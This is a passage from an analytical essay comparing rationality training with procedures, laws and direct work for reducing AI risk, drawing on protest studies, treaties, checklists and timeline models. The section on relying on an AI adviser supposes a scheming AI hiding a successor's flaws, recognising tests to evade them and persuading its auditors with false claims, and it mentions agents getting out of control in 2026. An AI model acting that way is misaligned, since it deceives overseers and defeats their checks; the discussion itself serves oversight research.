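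Measuring the effect of protests is hard because they tend to happen where people already agree with them. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) addressed this problem by using rainfall on April 15, 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people away in some places, so the study compared counties that were equally likely to have rain that day, some of which stayed dry. Republicans did better in the 2010 elections where it was dry and the rallies were larger, gaining an estimated 7 to 14 votes for each additional protester. So rallies can persuade or mobilise many more people than attend them. The finding may not apply to protests about AI, because the Tea Party worked through one party and concern about AI crosses party lines.

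Protests can also backfire. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that white voters in counties near peaceful protests became more likely to vote Democratic. Using rainfall much as Madestam and colleagues did, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans.

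The effect of nonviolent disruption is harder to judge. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil climate activists blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of the blockade. People campaigning to halt AI development might likewise make modest AI rules seem more reasonable. But the increase in support for Friends of the Earth was small, and people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade.

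### The nuclear freeze and the ozone layer

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s shows how much support a public campaign can win. In April 1980, the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check the other's compliance. On June 12, 1982, perhaps a million people marched in New York. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that year voters approved it in nine of the ten states that did so. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149.

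The freeze never happened. Within weeks of passing the freeze resolution, the House voted to fund a new missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that October, and in 1984 President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states. But Reagan had begun to speak more warmly of arms control, and in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated an entire class of missiles, about 2,700 of them. Some historians give the peace movement a good deal of credit. Others stress Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985. The treaty would hardly have been possible without Gorbachev, and American campaigners could not have arranged his rise to power. The campaign changed American politics in about two years, but actual cuts took more than seven and a half.

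The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging precedent. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but international talks went slowly. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty on September 16, 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

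The original Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they brought forward the end of CFC production in rich countries to 1996. Every country in the world eventually joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent. The protocol is the best historical support for gradual rules, because a weak agreement with regular reviews became a strict one within five years.

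A small number of companies make the chips and train the largest AI models, just as a small number made CFCs. That concentration helped make limits on CFCs possible. But CFCs were a minor product with substitutes in development, and the largest producer, DuPont, had supported limits since 1986. No substitute offers a country or a company what it hopes to get from superintelligence. Governments also had time for a second and third attempt at the CFC rules, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they will not have that time with AI.

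### Too slow, or too hasty

Governments can act quickly after a shock, although most of these dates support the view that politics is too slow for short timelines. American legislators first proposed stronger controls on medicines in 1933, but the bill stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking a liquid medicine that its manufacturer had mixed with a poisonous solvent. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months later.

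International agreements can speed up in the same way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link. By August all three countries had signed a treaty banning every test except those underground.

In each of these cases, a proposal had been waiting for more than four years, so the incident only removed the last obstacle. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a weaker effect so far, producing an accord without penalties, a planned hotline and bills that no chamber has passed. A more serious incident could do more, but no responsible campaigner can hope for one, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity may not survive the incident that finally persuades everybody.

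Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is a good example for opponents of hurried rules. Parliament passed it in about two months, after a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in May 1991. The act banned four types of dog, but officials had to identify them by appearance, so owners and the police argued in court over which dogs were banned. Until Parliament changed the law in 1997, judges had to order any banned dog killed, however gentle it was. Most bites came from other dogs, and the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The law may not have caused any of that increase, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

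Ministers chose the ban within days of the attack and left little time for anyone to question it. Congress passed the American medicines bill after five years of hearings and redrafting, and its requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it still stands. A government that wants to act quickly on AI can avoid the dog law's mistakes by showing critics its drafts now. It can also write an expiry date into any emergency rule, so that legislators must reconsider it once they are less frightened.

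## Better procedures and tools instead of better-trained people

A company or ministry can also change how it makes decisions without retraining anyone or waiting for a law. It can require managers to use a checklist, give them software to consult, or redesign the reports they read. This approach has the same aim as rationality training, but it doesn't rely on people remembering a lesson at the right moment.

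*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) divides remedies for bias into those that modify the decision-maker and those that modify the environment. If employees save too little for retirement, teaching them about compound interest modifies the decision-maker. An employer could instead modify the environment by showing them graphs of how their savings would grow, which helps them think about the choice. It could also offer a plan that takes higher contributions only out of future pay rises, which works even if their thinking doesn't improve.

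### A release decision with all the data

Suppose an AI company tests an agent 200 times before deciding whether to release it. The agent breaks its instructions in ten tests, and the report to managers describes only those ten. Five of the failures happened with internet access and five without, so access seems not to matter, and a 5 percent failure rate may look tolerable. Now suppose company rules require every such report to open with a table of all the tests.

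| | Broke its instructions | Followed them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With internet access | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Without internet access | 5 | 185 | 2.6% |

If customers will use the agent online, the managers are about to release a product that failed half of the relevant tests, and they can see this without any training. In the Carter Racing case, students had to think on their own of combining two charts, and most still chose wrongly after training.

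But somebody has to decide what the table shows. If it sorted the tests by length of task instead of internet access, the pattern might disappear. A checklist written in advance by several people can help. Soll and colleagues describe an experiment in which business students wrote down everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship, then saw a longer list compiled from other people's answers. On average they ticked 15 items as relevant, but they had thought of only about half of these themselves. A checklist still can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

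### Intelligence analysts and the matrix

American intelligence agencies adopted better procedures on a large scale after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 law required them to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each pair fits, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it wins. With five pieces of evidence, a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 would lose to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although hardly anything supports the second.

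In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique on 50 British analysts. They randomly chose half to learn and use it, while the rest worked however they liked. Everyone then estimated the chance that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve clues about him.

The technique did not improve the estimates. Its users were wrong by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been wrong by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 177 percent among users and 154 percent among the others. The users were much better at judging which clues were informative, but their answers were no more accurate.

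Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same analysts had worked. Four-fifths of those left to themselves had drawn up a similar table anyway, and most users of the technique had ignored the rule about counting only contrary evidence. So the two groups' methods were less different than the experiment intended. The users were also less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account, which was a costly omission. The correct answers were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, and the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. Someone who ignored all twelve clues and copied the population figures would have been wrong by only

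(3 + 5 + 16 + 14) ÷ 4 = 9.5 percentage points.

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the answers afterwards, which requires no extra work from the analysts. If someone's probabilities are 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120, the correction subtracts 5 points from each. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging everybody's corrected answers reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61 percent.

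That is less impressive than it sounds, since copying the population figures does almost as well. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it could not do for random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining just two or three people's answers, so an agency could get most of the benefit without needing a large group of analysts.

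This was one artificial puzzle, and the analysts had been in the job for only 14 months on average. Still, the agencies had even less evidence when they adopted the technique. The American government's guide called it "highly effective" without citing any evidence. A procedure can sound sensible and not work, so it needs testing as much as a course does.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. It requires the team to confirm the patient's identity, the operation they are about to perform and that they have considered certain precautions. In the first study, published in 2009, eight hospitals around the world introduced it. Their complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent, and their rate of in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

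Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists between 2008 and 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a one-fifth fall in the odds of death to a slight rise, but not with the near halving reported in 2009.

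Two surgeons who worked on the first study, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, dispute this reading in a published debate, Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). They say the Ontario researchers measured results too soon and included many minor operations in which hardly anyone dies. The minor operations explain little of this result, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.58 percent.

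Their better argument is about how hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used it, and almost all the large community hospitals later reported 99 or 100 percent. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. England also ordered hospitals to use the checklist without giving them much help, and they completed nearly all the paperwork but used the checklist inconsistently. In Scotland, where hospitals had careful support, deaths after surgery fell by 39 percent. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training cut deaths by 22 percent, while the state's other hospitals did not improve.

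David Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that hospitals able to complete a demanding voluntary programme were probably improving anyway. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, but say that even motivated teams need a tool. Scotland's results are harder to explain this way, because its programme was compulsory and deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall in the same way. However, the programme included safety measures besides the checklist.

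A government can order every hospital to use a checklist, but staff can tick the boxes without having the conversation it is meant to start. Staff at an AI company could likewise fill in a table of test results after their managers had decided to release a model. The checklist's best results came where teams were trained to use it, so better procedures may not remove the need to train people. They do make the training narrower, because a surgical team has to learn one routine that it uses at every operation.

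### AI as an aid to judgement

When the Center for Applied Rationality appealed for money in December 2025, one donor commented that from 2026 on, "being more rational is unlikely to be a 'human technique' only affair". The donor had used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to plan backwards from a goal, and found AI systems very good at rough numerical estimates. People were also experimenting with AI as a mediator in disagreements, much as in double crux. But the donor said that AI sometimes reinforced their delusions instead of helping them think.

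In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make the more ambitious argument that people worried about existential risk should put more effort into speeding up useful applications of AI. They group the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people anticipate problems and plan for them. For instance, an assistant that helps officials make sense of a fast-moving crisis might prevent a catastrophic decision. Coordination tools help groups with different interests work together, and risk-targeted tools address specific dangers.

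The coordination tools could help with the lack of trust between rivals in an assurance game, which training individuals doesn't solve. One of Forethought's examples is automated negotiation between AI companies or nations, which could find terms that human negotiators would miss. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping the bargain.

There is some experimental evidence that AI can help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant they could consult. Some had an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

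The deliberately flawed assistant also helped, which is odd. People may have benefited more from the information it gave them, or from having to think about a second opinion, than from the quality of its forecasts. If so, they may not be good at telling sound advice from unsound. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in this experiment, so its results are a poor guide to the size of the benefit now.

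### Relying on a persuasive adviser

A company that asks its own AI whether the next version is safe is relying on the kind of system it is trying to judge. That AI may miss the new version's flaws because it shares them, or, if it is scheming, notice them and keep quiet. The company could also consult another developer's model, or plant known flaws in a test system and see whether its AI reports them. These checks would catch an AI that carelessly missed flaws, but one that recognised the test could report the planted flaws and still mislead the company later.

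People may also believe an AI's bad advice because the AI argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI argues in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

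| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the subjects | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
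| AI | Written instructions | About 13 points |

In a separate experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of factual claims it made. It made about 37 per conversation, and the number predicted how far opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, which should worry anyone who plans to use AI as an adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong aims could use persuasion on its auditors. In these experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), so expertise may offer only limited protection.

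Changing the setting reduced the AI's lead more than training the debaters did. Coaching improved the debaters by only about one point, which could be chance. When the researchers instead limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A company could impose similar limits on AI advice about safety, and give staff time to check each claim before they decide. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. And the coaching taught people to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether training could help the people being persuaded.

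There are reasons not to be too alarmed. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A company need not give its AI adviser that instruction. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. But a company can decide to release a system the same afternoon it consults its adviser, before the effect fades.

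Decision-makers may also ignore such tools, or use them only to justify what they already wanted to do. Ontario's experience with checklists suggests that ordering them to use a tool won't be enough. Unlike a checklist, AI can save its users time, which gives them their own reason to use it. But a manager who uses AI to draft a release announcement hasn't necessarily asked it whether to release. To find out whether the advice matters, a company could have managers write down their own judgement before reading the AI's assessment, then record any change of mind and the reason for it. If nobody's judgement ever changed, the company would know that its managers were consulting the tool for show.

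## How the time left changes the comparison

A company can start using a checklist next month, but a schoolchild who learns to reason well today probably won't run a company or a ministry for decades. The last two premises of the rationality argument concern this delay and whether good decisions need anything besides training. Since nobody knows when the decisions must be made, testing these premises means asking how much a slow approach loses because it might arrive too late, and whether any extra good it does when it is on time makes up for that loss.

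### Early effort and late effort

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one main reason to work on a danger late, which is that people can see more clearly what to work on when the danger is closer. He calls the difficulty of seeing this in advance nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safe may learn at the end that a different kind matters more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

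Other kinds of effort do more good early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if someone corrects it soon. A person who learns a skill at 22 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 52, and supporters who join early have more time to recruit others, who can then recruit more. Ord adds, with less confidence, that some research has to start early because it has many stages that must be done in order.

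Ord names education and training as major examples of early work, and he points out that general-purpose resources stay useful even if people were worried about the wrong risk. This is probably the best argument so far for teaching people to reason long before the danger arrives.

But the argument for movement building depends on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050, so he was planning for another 25 to 35 years. He suggested that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, that takes about 25 years (1.2²⁵ ≈ 95). The same hour would become about six hours in ten years and less than one and a half in two years.

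In 2014, Ord recommended more of this preparatory work "over the next decade", then a shift towards specific research. That decade has ended. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. Even on this forecast, which is slower than many, his 2014 argument favours direct work more than it did when he wrote it.

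### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) qualified Ord's advice soon after he gave it. An extra person makes a bigger difference if AI comes early, because only those already at work will have had time to prepare for it, whereas many more people will have had time if it comes late.

He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort people put in. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to 1 divided by the number there will be in total. To compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, he multiplies three ratios:

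value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ for later) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on soon)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable, although they thought early AI less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumes instead that work on a problem attracts more work, which keeps growing until the deadline. Here only the chances and the effort so far matter, and the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes the later work about half again as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

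The numbers are very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates his colleagues gave for the first model produces 0.12, while multiplying the highest produces 153. His "soon" also ended in 2035, a date that many forecasters now consider quite likely. These problems don't undermine his reasoning that an early deadline deserves more work than its probability alone suggests. He recommended separate efforts for the different dates rather than a single strategy for all of them, and didn't conclude that everyone should prepare for the early one.

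### An illustrative calculation

To see how much lateness matters, suppose the deadline falls in year 2, 5, 10 or 20, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. These made-up numbers roughly match the spread that Ord reports for Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, though some decisions have to be made before the AI they concern arrives.

Suppose also that people who already have the skills for direct work, such as safety research or drafting laws, can help from year 2. Training people already in post helps from year 5, because somebody has to design the courses, persuade busy officials and managers to attend, and reach enough of them to matter. Training students helps from year 10. Nobody has measured these lags, and an approach counts as in time if it starts helping by the year of the deadline. Student training is then in time with probability

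0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45.

To match direct work, it has to do about 2.2 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.45) in the cases where it is in time. The table also includes a faster forecast, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the same four years.

| Approach | Chance of being in time | Good it must do when in time, relative to direct work | Chance, faster forecast | Good it must do, faster forecast |
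|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work by people already able | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training people in post | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Training students | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 5 |

These figures are very bad for the sufficiency claim. Even if training students worked perfectly without any other help, it would come too late in 55 percent of cases under the first forecast and 80 percent under the second.

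The marginal claim holds up better, because a handicap of 2.2 or even 5 isn't enormous. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its value because AI could arrive first, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

Student training is unlikely to have an advantage of that size, because so few students will ever take part in a decision about AI. Suppose that one student in 1,000 does, compared with one in 10 of the officials and managers a trainer might choose. The officials and managers then have 100 times as much influence per person but are only about 1.7 times as likely to be in time (0.75 ÷ 0.45), so the choice of whom to train matters far more than the delay.

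The lags also vary within each approach. A trainer who already has the attention of ministers might affect a decision within months, in which case the deadline wouldn't reduce the expected benefit. A law that took as long as the EU's duties on general-purpose models, 64 months from proposal to enforcement, would have the same 0.45 chance of being in time as training students, while one as quick as California's would always be in time.

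### If success is worth more at some dates

So far the example has treated good decisions as equally valuable whenever the deadline falls. In a rough research note, two researchers at Forethought tried to estimate how good the future would be if AI research became fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045 and AI did not then take over. On their scale, 0 is as bad as an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each researcher multiplied four probabilities, and the table labels their answers A and B.

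| Researcher and date | Nobody seizes extreme power | No other catastrophe | People with good enough values have power | Society develops and combines its values well | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2027 | 76% | 97% | 57% | 50% | 0.21 |
| A, 2035 | 80% | 96% | 65% | 55% | 0.27 |
| A, 2045 | 75% | 95% | 55% | 40% | 0.16 |
| B, 2027 | 80.1% | 98.5% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 0.044 |
| B, 2035 | 86.5% | 97% | 19.5% | 41.6% | 0.068 |
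| B, 2045 | 80.1% | 95.5% | 13.7% | 40.1% | 0.042 |

(For 2045 the researchers themselves give 0.14 and 0.043, but their four probabilities multiply to the figures shown here.)

Avoiding a takeover is therefore worth 1.29 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines according to A, and 1.54 times as much according to B. Both expect that with a few more years, institutions would have time to learn and AI would advance more gradually once it could do its own research. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think an authoritarian government in the lead would make things worse.

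A calls several of the numbers "illegible guesses". The two researchers' estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of about four. They agree that 2035 is the best date, but this is only weak evidence because they worked on the question together.

The weights hardly change the comparison between training and direct work. If years 2, 10 and 20 in the first forecast stand for 2027, 2035 and 2045, with year 5 halfway between the first two, student training has to do 2.3 times as much good as direct work on A's figures and 2.1 times as much on B's, instead of 2.2. For training people already in post, the factor stays at about 1.3.

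The weights matter more to someone choosing which date to prepare for. Suppose she could lower the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point on 2035 timelines. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, she should prepare for 2027 only if she could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on 2027 timelines. If 2035 is twice as likely, the threshold rises to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

The two researchers think that experienced people who can start direct work today plausibly pass this test, because if little time remains, few other able people will be ready to do the work. Funders, however, can't usefully spend tens of billions in a year or two, because most of the organisations they might support have yet to find and train staff. With more time, they could build up those organisations, and they might also have a period when they could pay for large numbers of AI workers that are about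 as capable as people and still under control. So the researchers advise funders to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. For work on improving the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, they tentatively suggest 2045, because a takeover would waste that work and they think one is less likely when there is more time.

Someone who already trains officials is like the experienced people in this argument, and should probably train them now. A donor who wants to pay for university courses in reasoning is like the funders, but even if they had until 2035, the students would have little time to reach an influential position.

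Funders who follow the advice to aim at 2035 should still spend early, because organisations need money well before 2035 to be ready by then. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the funder should spend 25 to 35 percent of that money each year, depending on how hard the problem is. If the median is 2050, the funder should spend about 5 to 15 percent. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent a year. Their results depend on many guessed inputs, but they fit the advice to aim at 2035.

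### The case for patience

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger case for slow work in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks nobody could make AGI safe within five years, so people who can't help if it comes that soon should work on things that will help in 20 or 50 years instead of worrying about the five-year case. He also expects AGI to need new ideas about intelligence. Original thinkers have to develop these one after another, and more researchers or computing power would speed that up very little.

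His median date was about 2075, which now looks late. Even Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, expects AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045. But AI may still have gaps of the kind Benson-Tilsen describes. Ord points out that the biggest recent advances have been in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can try a problem repeatedly and check each answer. An AI learning to run a café profitably that way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord's own 80 percent range for transformative AI is from about 3 to 100 years away.

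Benson-Tilsen's argument about funders holds up even if most people in the field are right that AGI is close. If every funder ranks projects by the same forecast and pays only for the few at the top, projects that would help within ten years get plenty of money, and one that would help in thirty gets nothing, although it might have been the best use of the last million. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and funders see no good ones to support.

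Ord offers his own career as evidence that slow projects can succeed. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI might be too close, but many people working on those threats have told him it inspired them. His examples include only projects that succeeded. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, so the book would keep about 80 percent of its value.

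None of this shows that rationality training is the right slow project. It has to compete with founding research fields, building institutions and finding ways to verify a treaty, all of which Ord also recommends. Benson-Tilsen prefers research into raising human intelligence, and a kind of empathy thorough enough that an AI developer could hear "if you succeed, everyone dies" and take it in. Both resemble the rationality proposal in trying to improve the people who decide, but he treats them as new and neglected projects. Slow work is also less urgent in one respect. If AI takes decades, governments and others will probably spend far more on the problem later, so each early contribution will matter less.

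Even so, delaying slow work makes it less likely to be ready in time. If student training in the example began in year 5 instead of now, it would miss the year-10 deadline as well, and its chance of being in time would fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

### What an emergency does to judgement

Short timelines could also damage the decisions people are trying to improve. Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, argues in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that the right response to an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well people know what to do. Someone with five hours to fix a problem might skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year should keep sleeping normally. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what she needs, so she may be right to take a mind-numbing job with long hours. A person who doesn't know how to solve her problem should protect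 her health, curiosity and friendships, because she can't tell which of her abilities she will need.

Salamon thinks AI risk is mostly a problem of the last kind. She wouldn't be very surprised if the most dangerous period came either within a couple of years or more than thirty years from now, and she thinks people poorly understand how to make AI safe. So she favours general capacities, such as trust in one another's word, honesty under pressure and practice at finishing projects together. Several people have told her that working on AI safety or effective altruism cost them their serious hobbies or intellectual interests. She has also heard that rushed people often make worse decisions.

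Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, points out that believing time is short can also make every opportunity look like one of the last. This encourages impulsive choices and makes it easy to overlook options that take longer to produce results. Her answer is to plan work as if AI were coming soon, but the rest of life as if it weren't.

That distinction also answers part of Salamon's argument. Exhaustion is a reason to work sensible hours, but people can work sensible hours on a project that will finish next year. A commenter on Salamon's post replied that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking down. Both are generalising from people they know, so neither can say which mistake is more common.

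Salamon's point about poor maps is stronger, but it applies to some work more than others. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe, but people do know how to find security holes in a company's systems, test whether an agent follows its instructions, and draft a law that requires companies to report incidents. They understand these tasks well enough to justify concentrating on them.

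If hurry does damage judgement, training may help people make better decisions under time pressure. Police work is full of hurried decisions, and the Chicago officers who practised finding other explanations for people's behaviour used force less often afterwards. The managers of an AI company could practise release decisions in the same way, with incomplete data and a rival about to launch. A company can also reduce the hurry by setting a minimum time between the last test result and the decision.

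### When a mixture does better

If every extra pound did as much good as the one before it, a donor should give everything to the approach with the highest expected benefit. Usually, though, returns diminish because the most useful work gets done first. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the best split gives each approach a share proportional to the good it does if it is in time, multiplied by its chance of being in time. If student training and direct work did equal good when in time, their shares on the first forecast would be in the ratio 0.45 to 1, giving student training 31 percent of the effort. On the faster forecast, it would get 17 percent. If student training did only a tenth as much good as direct work, it would get about 4 percent on the first forecast.

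These are shares of everyone's effort, so the best choice for one person depends on what others are doing. To illustrate Benson-Tilsen's complaint about funders with numbers, suppose 98 people do direct work and two train students, and both kinds of work do equal good when they come in time. Another person would add 1 ÷ 98 ≈ 0.010 by doing direct work, but 0.45 ÷ 2 = 0.225 by training students. Even if training did only a tenth as much good, that person would still achieve about twice as much by training students.

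The answer changes if 10,000 people are already training students. One more would add only 0.000045, far less than she could add by doing direct work. Whether rationality training is neglected therefore depends on whether ordinary teaching counts as such training. Few people teach general reasoning for its own sake, but a great many teach statistics and science, and what students learned in at least one ordinary statistics course seems to have carried over a little to questions about baseball.

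The logarithmic rule also overstates what the first few people can achieve. Cook and Corlouer assume instead that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A small budget spread over five approaches might leave all of them on the flat early part, as when a treaty has some inspectors but too few to catch cheating.

A mixture has a further advantage when approaches depend on one another. Suppose a good outcome requires both a working safety method and company directors willing to use it. Each starts with an independent 20 percent chance, and a donor has ten grants, each of which raises one of the chances by 5 percentage points. Giving all ten to one approach produces

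0.70 × 0.20 = 14 percent,

while giving five to each produces

0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20 percent.

If either approach would be enough alone, the donor does better by concentrating. Giving all ten grants to one approach yields a 76 percent chance of success (1 − 0.30 × 0.80), while an even split yields about 70 percent (1 − 0.55 × 0.55). Cook and Corlouer find a similar pattern. In their model, the allocation is roughly even between safety research and influence over AI development, but nearly all the money goes to research when one can fully replace the other.

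The events of 2026 look more like the case that needs both a method and directors who see the danger clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents got out of control, but the pauses helped only because staff could find out what had gone wrong and fix some of it. A method doesn't help if no company will pay for it, and directors without a method can only stop work, and their rivals may not. So the sufficiency claim would probably be false even with unlimited time.

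Ord thinks individuals should mostly specialise, while governments and the wider community make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. An engineer who can improve an AI company's monitoring this year should carry on, and so should a civil servant with a rare chance of running a ministry in ten years. But somebody has to keep track of who is preparing for what, or everyone may assume that someone else is covering the dates they have left out.
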